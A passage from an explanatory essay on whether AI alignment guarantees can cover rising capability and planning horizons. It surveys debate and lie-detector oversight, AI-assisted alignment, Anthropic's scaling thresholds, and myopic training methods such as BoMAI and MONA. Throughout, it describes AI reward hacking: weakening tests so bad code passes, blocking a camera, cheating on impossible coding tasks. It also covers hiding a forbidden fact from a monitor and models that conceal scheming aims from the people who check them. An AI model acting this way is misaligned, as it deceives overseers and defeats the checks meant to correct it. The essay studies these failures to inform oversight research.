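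The percentages are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from a small Llama model to an early 2025 version of GPT-4o, and current models are far stronger. The Houdinis were prompted to play a role, and pretending to escape is much easier than escaping. The percentages could be much too high or much too low, so the slopes are probably the more useful result.

Even a much better success rate wouldn't be reassuring if companies had to repeat the process for every new generation of models. If oversight had a 10% chance of failing in each generation and any failure were permanent, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after seven generations.

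### What a weak overseer needs

More recent work suggests that the size of the gap is not the only thing that matters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of the model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. This judge was compared with one that heard only the proposer argue for its own answer. The score below is the average of how well the judge identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones.

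| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
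| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The judges in the top two rows were behind by 8.5 and 8.7 percentage points, but only one benefited from a critic. The judge that was furthest behind also benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge mostly repeated what the critic said. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable. But if the finding holds up, a developer can't determine a safe gap from two models' general ratings, and would have to test whether that particular judge checks that particular critic's claims on the kind of task they care about.

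The best way to use a weak judge may also change as the gap grows. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with the collaborative procedure, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A company whose overseers were falling behind might therefore need to switch from debate to collaboration. Christiano could accept that upkeep if the company knew when to switch.

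It isn't clear how far results with AI judges apply to people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference stated in its title, although some of the AI judges were only slightly weaker than the debaters, and the questions needed specialist knowledge more than long reasoning. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found that people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. The two simple oversight procedures they tested gave no overall advantage. Perhaps more information alone doesn't help people much, and they need someone to argue against the answer.

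Another approach is to build the overseer from the model, so that the overseer improves as the model does. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple lie detector on the internal activity of language models. During later training, they sent the answers it flagged to a trusted reviewer and the rest to a cheaper reviewer that lies could fool. With the detector set to catch 99% of the deceptive answers in the training data, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion.

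This is the kind of trend Christiano hoped for, since the technique works better on larger models. But 14% is still high. A detector that still caught 99% of lies would miss at most 1%, so the lies that remained after training must have been harder to detect than the ones in the data. The method also works poorly on new kinds of data. Detectors were set to catch 90% of lies. One trained on the right dataset wrongly flagged 0.3% of a Llama model's honest answers and 1.9% of a Qwen model's, while detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7–14% for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen. Each new kind of task may therefore need its own labelled examples of lying. Providing them will stay easy only while someone can still tell which answers are lies.

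Almost all of these experiments use short tasks, such as a single program, a puzzle or a few rounds of argument. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* distinguishes work that people can't understand from work that is merely too long to read comfortably, and puts the models of its time in the second group. A month-long build can produce too much for its overseers to read, even if they would understand every change. They wouldn't see the rewritten test even if they were as capable as the model.

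## The view that each guarantee need cover only a stated range

Christiano objected to techniques that need a steady supply of new ideas, but other researchers accept that need and expect AI to help meet it. They want to align each generation of models well enough that it can help align the next, and to check again at every step. The company with the payments project could test its coding agent on jobs of up to a week and then have it build better checks for month-long jobs. The company would not give the agent month-long jobs until those checks worked.

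### Aligning only the next system

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a goal well short of a uniform guarantee. He wants people to build a superintelligent AI, one far better than human experts at almost every kind of thinking, and get its main benefits without losing control. A stricter standard, which he calls "safety at all scales", would also require knowing how to safely build the most powerful AI that technology will ever allow. Carlsmith doesn't think people should try now to foresee every problem this would raise, or assume that one technique has to work at every level of capability. He thinks they should get safe help from the first superintelligent systems and work out the next step with them. He argues that if those systems try their hardest and can't find a safe way to go further, humans wouldn't have found one alone.

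He accepts that a solution in this sense may not be enough, because it need not be permanent and one company could achieve it while a less careful one loses control of its own AI.

AIs could start helping with alignment research before superintelligence. In a later essay on automating this research, Carlsmith adopts alignment researcher Jan Leike's idea of a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Such an AI doesn't have to be fit to run a company or act freely in the world. People may also be able to recognise a good research idea they couldn't have come up with.

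Carlsmith argues that aligning a superintelligence with the help of a weaker AI researcher is at least as feasible as having humans do all the work. If humans can align a superintelligence unaided, they can also align the weaker AI, which should be no harder, and then use its help with the superintelligence. If they can't, they may still be able to align the weaker AI.

That argument is about what is possible and doesn't establish which route is riskier. An AI that can do alignment research can probably do ordinary AI research too, and may speed up capabilities more than safety. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do top-level alignment research. This suggests that AI will be able to give useful help with alignment before humans lose control, but perhaps not long before.

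How much an AI researcher helps also depends on how well people can judge its work. Carlsmith thinks the work is easiest to judge when the aim is to improve a number, as in much capabilities research. Ordinary experimental science is harder to judge, but people have a good record of judging it. Their record is much worse on conceptual questions, where they can't run an experiment or check a proof. Alignment research includes a lot of experimental work and some conceptual work. Carlsmith would automate the experiments first and use them to test ways of judging the conceptual work. Humans could supervise throughout.

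### Thresholds and safety cases

AI companies mark the limit of a bounded guarantee with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they plan to have stronger safeguards in place. The guarantee can be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. When a model reaches the threshold, the old safety case no longer applies and the company needs a new one.

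Anthropic has made a bounded claim of this kind. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It also argued that this assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was close to a renewed guarantee. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), provides for regular risk reports and external review. It also separates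 the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for this separation: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Renewal depends on a commitment to stop. If the next technique isn't ready and the company goes ahead anyway, the guarantee has simply expired.

The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the safeguards attached to it. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. After readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth of capabilities or the productivity of researchers, Anthropic clarified that it meant the growth of capabilities.

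Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model that shows how different the two are. Capabilities grow because companies use more computing power and because they find better algorithms. If these contribute growth rates c and a, capabilities grow at c + a. To double that total while computing power grows as before, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

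(2(c + a) − c) / a = 2 + c/a

Algorithmic progress would have to speed up by a factor of 3 if the two contributions are equal, and Cotra works with a range of about 2 to 3. She also assumes that this progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so it rises with the square root of labour. AI would then have to multiply researchers' labour by 4 to 9. Because good ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, she guesses that the multiplier needed today is about 10.

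In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up algorithmic progress by only 41%, and overall progress by about 21% if c and a are equal. A threshold that could mean either doubled productivity or doubled overall progress might therefore apply when overall progress is about 21% faster or when it is 100% faster.

### Ten handovers in a row

Suppose there are ten handovers between today's AI and superintelligence, and in each one a generation of models helps align the next. Suppose also that each handover has a 95% chance of producing a successor aligned well enough to continue. If the handovers are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a 95% chance overall, each handover would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

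The result changes a great deal if people can catch and repair failures, or if the failures share a cause.

| Assumption about failures | Chance of ten handovers without a lasting failure |
|---|---|
| Independent, none repaired | 60% |
| Independent, half repaired in time | 78% |
| Independent, 90% repaired in time | 95% |
| One shared cause, so all ten succeed or all ten fail | 95% |

Catching and repairing nine failures in ten therefore has the same effect as cutting the failure rate from 5% to 0.5%. But some failures are harder to catch than others. People will eventually notice a model that rewrites tests, but they may not notice one that deliberately hides its aims. If such a model then checks its successor, later repairs become less likely too. The chance of catastrophe is lower than the 40% chance of at least one unrepaired failure, because a weak misaligned model may do little damage.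 That is less reassuring by the ninth handover, when the models are probably more capable.

The last row of the table also describes a uniform guarantee, in which a single argument covers all ten generations and is either right or wrong. A renewed programme needs 99.5% reliability at each step to match one technique trusted at 95%. But nobody has such a technique, and Christiano gave himself at best even odds of finding a strategy that met his standard. His estimate and the 60% measure different things, but they help explain why somebody might prefer ten imperfect handovers to a search for one lasting solution.

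Whether failures share a cause also affects how much people can learn from success. If failures are independent and the 95% figure is right, nine good handovers don't change the tenth's chance of success. If the only possible cause of failure would have been present from the start, nine good handovers are strong evidence that it is absent. But a cause that appears only at a certain level of capability, such as a model's ability to interfere with its own training, could still make the tenth fail.

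Within a single handover, checks catch fewer misaligned models when their misses share a cause. Suppose a company runs three checks and each misses 10% of misaligned models. If the misses are independent, only 0.1% of those models pass all three checks, but if a shared cause makes every check miss the same models, 10% do.

### Safety assessments that mislead without sabotage

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that shared blind spots could mislead a whole programme of this kind. In the programme they describe, humans and many copies of one model, Agent N, research how to align Agent N+1 and then estimate the probability that it isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, Agent N+1 goes into use and helps to assess Agent N+2.

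Bowkis and colleagues assume that no agent is sabotaging the research. They also set aside the case in which nobody finds a way to align the next agent, since people would at least know they had failed. They worry that people could fail but believe they had succeeded.

Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. One such task is deciding what a test reveals about alignment. Nobody can safely rehearse with a dangerous AI, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much evidence of alignment a good result provides.

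Another difficulty is combining the evidence. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, Agent N writes ten papers, each giving some reason to think Agent N+1 isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose researchers start with even odds that Agent N+1 is scheming, and each paper halves those odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong. If it is, the papers are worthless and the probability is still 50%. The overall probability is then about 5%, roughly 50 times as high, even though no single paper contains a mistake.

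Human researchers make errors like these too. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk. So outside reviewers can catch a poor assessment, at least when people can follow the argument.

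Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it. Copies of one model tend to share the same faults, and they can produce far more work than people have time to read. Models already make some of these errors on hard tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default.

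Science usually recovers from bad judgment because later experiments expose it. Physicists once believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, but abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this, because a company might deploy a misaligned AI before anyone discovers the error in its safety assessment. This is Yudkowsky's worry about the first critical try, and it applies mainly to the later handovers, when a misaligned model could do irreversible harm.

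Bowkis and colleagues disagree with Carlsmith about how far success on work that people can check carries over to work they can't. Carlsmith hopes that a great many automated experiments will improve people's methods of judging conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can directly measure whether an AI's skill carries over to a task if nobody can evaluate its work on that task. They suggest practising on questions experts can answer but non-experts can't, and on finished research projects whose results the AI hasn't seen. If non-experts with AI help reached the right conclusions in these tests, Carlsmith's plan would look much better. Until someone has done this at scale, the argument shows how a careful programme could go wrong, but not how likely that is.

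A uniform guarantee would require some of the same difficult judgments as a renewed one, but researchers could spend years checking a single argument, whereas a renewed guarantee needs a new assessment for every generation of models.

### Whether renewal can keep pace

The time available for each assessment depends on how fast AI improves. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

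The estimate is uncertain. On Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

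Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which lies well inside that interval, so the measurement is too imprecise to establish exactly when the company crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold in July.

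On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy rightly allows this. Faster research shows up in benchmark scores only after it has produced a better model, so a company that waits for the scores will always be late. Anthropic also acknowledged in its filings that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

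If Anthropic did cross the threshold by mid-July, almost four months passed before it announced this. At the rate Faisal reported, the length of the tasks models can finish doubles in about that time. Outside evaluators may not provide much more warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. A company could respond by setting its thresholds well below the dangerous level, but it would then have to adopt stronger safeguards earlier, possibly before it needs them.

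Tests on full-length tasks will also take longer. Suppose each new range covers tasks four times as long as the last. At Faisal's rate, models pass through every range in about seven months. An agent that works five times as fast as a person finishes a one-month task in six days and a 16-month task in about three months. A 64-month task takes it more than a year, and by then models would have left that range. Running many copies at once gives the company more results but doesn't shorten any single run. The company would eventually need a guarantee that doesn't depend on watching complete tasks.

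AI could also speed up safety research, and the case for a minimal viable product depends on this. If both kinds of research went ten times faster, safety would fall no further behind. But METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where AI help is easiest to check, and much alignment research is less well specified and harder to check. There is also little evidence about Anthropic's priorities. Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

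Developers can also make time by slowing down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). At the end of November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation and described steps Anthropic had already taken. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that its next model required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, so it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. A renewed guarantee is supposed to work this way, although one commenter wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs.

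The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its model to estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days. Lifland (2026) reports the figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* but thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The six weeks still give its staff more time to protect and align that particular AI model, but they do much less for anyone who needs more time before AI becomes dangerous.

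A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
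| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are Lifland's forecasts, and he stresses that those for the longer wait are very uncertain. They assume that the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about using safety assessments to decide when development may continue. Amodei would let governments block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects the decisions to be contested, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a limit works even if nobody can tell whether a safety case is sound.

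Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that needs longer than that to renew its guarantee has to give up its lead or persuade its rivals to wait, so Lifland wants a pause in AI research now and an international agreement to slow down.

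## The view that AI should be kept to short planning horizons

Companies have to keep renewing their guarantees partly because AI keeps taking on longer tasks. The fourth position is that H should be kept small. Many of the most worrying failures need a plan with several stages, such as spending an hour weakening a test suite so that a month of poor code will pass. An agent that cannot benefit from anything that happens later has no reason to weaken the tests. A guarantee would then need to cover only short horizons, and it might hold there however capable the agent became.

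But people want AI to do long jobs like the payments system, which still takes a month to build. So most of the proposals allow long tasks and shorten only the training horizon or the goal horizon. The foresight those tasks need then has to come from somewhere else, and the proposals differ mainly in where they get it.

### Approval, imitation and LCDT

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Christiano suggested that an AI could get its foresight from its overseer. He imagined an agent, Arthur, who works for a person, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest rating. Arthur can take actions whose benefits arrive next month, but only if Hugh would see why they are worth taking. Christiano hoped to begin with simple agents and simple overseers and improve both together. He also recognized that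 Arthur may pass up actions whose consequences Hugh would welcome but can't anticipate.

An agent could instead copy a person who plans ahead. *Open Problems in Myopia*, co-written by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, describes an imitator that tries only to match what a human would do at the current step. An imitator that aimed for accuracy over a whole year might nudge its user into dull, repetitive work because it's easier to predict. The myopic imitator would never copy less accurately now to make later copying easier. A perfect myopic imitator would be about as safe as the human, but an imperfect one could be unsafe.

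*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* aims to rule out deception without reducing an AI's other abilities. A decision theory is a rule for choosing between actions, given beliefs about what they cause. An agent using LCDT plans as if its actions could not change what any other agent decides. It would see no point in fooling a code reviewer, because it treats the reviewer's decision as fixed.

LCDT also treats the agent's own future self as another agent, and critics objected that this rules out ordinary planning. An agent that assumes its actions today can't affect what it does tomorrow has to achieve its goal in a single action. LCDT also requires a definition of what counts as an agent. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Hubinger calls LCDT a proof of concept and expects the final solution to look quite different.

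### A theorem about an agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proves a theorem about an imaginary agent, BoMAI, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn nothing. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received every reward it cares about, so it has no use for power outside the room.

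This argument applies even to highly capable agents. Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI would keep doing its task even if it were omniscient and knew exactly how to seize control of its reward. That would satisfy half of Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, but BoMAI fails the other half, because an agent that could bring about anything it chose could reach through the walls that confine it. Still, the argument comes close to a guarantee with no limit on capability (C), as long as the horizon (H) is one episode.

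BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and it might learn the wrong thing. It builds world-models, which are programs that predict what it will observe and how much reward it will get. One model might take the reward to be the number the operator types, while another might take it to be the number in a particular memory cell. The two make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But the memory can be changed, since the rewards are only "set in silicon", as Cohen and colleagues put it. An agent that believed the second model might try to trick the operator into starting some process, after leaving the room, that changes the cell.

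Past data can't separate two models that have always agreed, so Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour one of them from the start. Each model's initial probability is proportional to

βˡ

where l is the amount of memory the model uses to simulate events during an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need extra memory. If it needs 40 extra cells and β is ½, it starts out about a trillion times less likely than an otherwise similar model that tracks only the room.

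The proofs rest on two main assumptions:

- **Prior support.** The true environment is among the world-models BoMAI considers from the start. So is the true behaviour of a human mentor, who takes over some episodes so that BoMAI can learn by watching.
- **Space requirements.** Take any very accurate model in which this episode's rewards depend on outside events that this episode's actions caused. Such a model needs more memory than the true one.

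The first assumption gives a result about ability. With probability 1, BoMAI eventually earns at least about as much reward per episode as the mentor, and it calls on the mentor less and less. Adding the second assumption gives the result about safety. Call a model benign if this episode's rewards don't depend on anything outside the room that this episode's actions caused. Then

P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) → 1 as β → 0

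Theorems about very capable agents are rare in alignment research, but this one guarantees less than it may seem to. It doesn't give the episode by which BoMAI becomes safe, and it allows a dangerous model before then. For any particular β, the probability that BoMAI eventually becomes safe may be below 1. The prior support assumption also makes BoMAI impossible to run, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world alongside a huge number of alternatives. The evidence for the space assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard and found that they used more memory in larger environments.

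The theorem also covers only BoMAI's ambition, so it doesn't guarantee honest answers. BoMAI earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are right. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the mistakes and adjust the procedure. That seems reasonable for a mathematical proof, but less so for the design of a chemical plant. The horizon is also a practical problem for the payments company, because a month-long episode would keep the operator locked in the room for a month.

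### How MONA changes the training objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) offer a method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which works on ordinary language models and needs no sealed room. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets an undeserved reward only by combining two or more steps, such as writing weak tests and then writing bad code that passes them.

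Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of present and later rewards. For an action a in situation s, MONA drops all the later terms and maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. So the agent can still learn actions whose benefits come much later, but only from the overseer's forecast, which the overseer has to make without seeing what the action led to.

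Suppose an agent writes tests and then writes code to pass them. An overseer reads the tests and gives thorough ones an approval score of 0.8 and weak ones, which look a little thin, a score of 0.6. The reward for the code is the share of the agent's own tests that the code passes. Thorough tests are hard to pass, so they lead to a final reward of 0.5, while weak ones lead to 1.0.

| Choice at the first step | Approval | Final reward | Sum |
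|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tests | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Weak tests | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Without discounting (γ = 1), ordinary reinforcement learning favours weak tests, even though the overseer prefers honest ones. Discounting favours honest tests only when γ is below 0.4. MONA favours them because it bases the first step's reward on the overseer's ratings, which are 0.8 for honest tests and 0.6 for weak ones. The agent is still rewarded at the second step for passing whatever tests it wrote, but the first step gets no credit for making the second one easy.

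This works even if the overseer doesn't suspect a trick, as long as thin tests look slightly worse than thorough ones. But if the thin tests had looked better and earned 0.9, MONA would have favoured them too. That would be single-step reward hacking, which MONA doesn't address. An agent might also hack the reward entirely within the second step, by writing code that just returns the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues leave these cases to other methods, such as better oversight.

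The MONA paper also uses a diagram of causal influences to prove that an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control every later situation and reward in the episode, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current situation, reward and approval. A MONA agent may still try to mislead the overseer about its current action, but it gains nothing by preparing to deceive the overseer later.

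MONA can also do better than imitation. If the approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn from that point on, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. Christiano's self-driving car copied the expert's slow reactions because its training rewarded copying. A MONA car could learn to brake sooner, because the expert can recognise that braking sooner would have led to a better position. With ideal approval, MONA would find the best possible policy.

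None of this proves that a MONA agent never hacks. The first half of a hack may happen to look good to the overseer, and the agent could then exploit it at a later step. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than an agent searching for such hacks, because unplanned hacks should be rare. That is plausible, but it is an empirical judgment that they don't derive from the theorem. Removing the incentive to plan such hacks during training also doesn't determine what aims the trained agent ends up with.

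### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then the code to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were correct, but did not score how much of the problem they covered. Farquhar and colleagues told Gemini to act like a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems too well for training to show much effect. They trained one version with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA, using the same rewards, and ran each version ten times.

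After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's code sorted it. The ordinary agent earned more of the reward used in training, but the MONA agent did better on a separate set of good tests.

The second environment tested for hidden reasoning. The agent summarised a case and then made a decision from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of one fact that the decision wasn't supposed to use. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to pass that fact through the summary without alerting the monitor, and its decisions scored higher than they could have without it. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the forbidden fact, the ordinary agent's performance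 fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using the fact.

Both of those environments have only two steps. To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used a toy agent on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode as soon as it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to push in only one. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera and then get both into the hole unseen.

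The experiments in this environment, called Camera Dropbox, varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With a horizon of one step and good approval, the agent delivered one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. With random errors in the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but even when the errors were large, it performed well without hacking at some horizons. Without approval, an agent with a very short horizon often delivered no boxes.

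In one variation of the experiment, the agent always blocked the camera at the start of training. Training with MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the right behaviour from scratch, so MONA doesn't work merely by keeping the agent from discovering the trick. In another variation, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the planning horizon could be before hacking appeared.

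The second variation suggests setting H₀ below the length of the shortest hack. Researchers can count the steps in a grid, but nobody knows how long the shortest hack is in a payments system, and a more capable agent may well find a shorter one. The safe horizon could therefore shrink as C grows, in which case bounding only the horizon would not be enough for a guarantee. Farquhar and colleagues similarly acknowledge that very capable agents may need quite small steps, and that nobody is sure how small.

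### Approval that depends on results

An overseer who isn't sure how good a set of tests is might let the project run and see how it turns out. This sounds sensible, but it brings back the incentive that MONA removed. In the example above, let the overseer's approval be a weighted average of their own judgment and the final reward, with weight w on the final reward. The approval is then

honest tests: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

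weak tests: 0.6(1 − w) + 1.0w = 0.6 + 0.4w

Once w passes 2/7, or about 29%, the overseer gives weak tests the higher approval. The training still has the same short horizon, but the long-term reward now affects it through the overseer's approval.

Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen in their hidden-reasoning environment. They gave the agent's summary to a fixed copy of the model, which made the decision, and they used that decision's score as approval. The agent could no longer gain by cooperating with its later self, but it learned to influence the fixed model instead, and the forbidden information again affected the decisions.

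Approval can depend on results to different degrees. It is safest when overseers ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans the overseers could carry out. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser standard, in which the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. An overseer could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, but traders who notice a hidden trick might correctly predict a high reward without revealing the trick. Approval depends most on results when the overseer plays out the whole task with the agent and passes the reward back, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

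Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test this range. Instead of repeating the full training, he first checked the original comparison using the results that Farquhar and colleagues had released. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

That MONA agent had perfect approval, calculated from a policy that already solved the task properly. Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples. One simple model predicted how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, another how likely it was to be part of a hack, and the approval was the first prediction minus the second. His best agent with learned approval never hacked either, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

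This result is hard to interpret because Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and, as he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training could make it competent, or it could bring the hacking back. Heath also left more strongly results-based kinds of approval, such as simulating the rest of the task, to future work. His study therefore supports the original contrast, but the direct evidence that results-based approval restores hacking still comes from the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues.

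### What a short horizon costs

A MONA agent doesn't learn a strategy, even an excellent one, if the overseer can't see the point of it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer would have given it low approval, so MONA would probably never have taught it. Go has a perfect measure of success, so a baffling move that wins must be good. A payments system has no such measure, so a baffling change that raises its score may be either brilliant or a hack.

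For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the models of early 2025. They recommended more monitoring first, and saw MONA as a method for systems whose tricks people can't reliably detect. But they warned against using a weak monitor as part of the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, because an agent penalised for sending malicious code might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A company that waits until its monitors fail before adopting MONA may therefore not notice the failure.

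Overseers also have to judge every step. If a month-long build has 2,000 steps and each takes three minutes to assess, reviewing one attempt takes 100 hours, and training needs many attempts. A company can have another model assess the steps, as Farquhar and colleagues did, but training then depends on how well that model judges unfamiliar work. Larger steps would save time, but they would make it easier for the agent to hide a hack within a single step.

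Yudkowsky raises a more basic doubt about whether a myopic system could do anything important. In the comments on Hubinger's post, he discusses an AI that designs a nanosystem, a molecular-scale machine whose effects have to unfold over hours and days. He argues that this task requires looking ahead, however the AI works internally. Another commenter restates this as a kind of conservation law, which Yudkowsky endorses: if an AI's plans succeed in producing specific far-reaching consequences, the AI must have reasoned about far-reaching consequences. A third commenter paraphrases him as saying that power and long-term reasoning go together.

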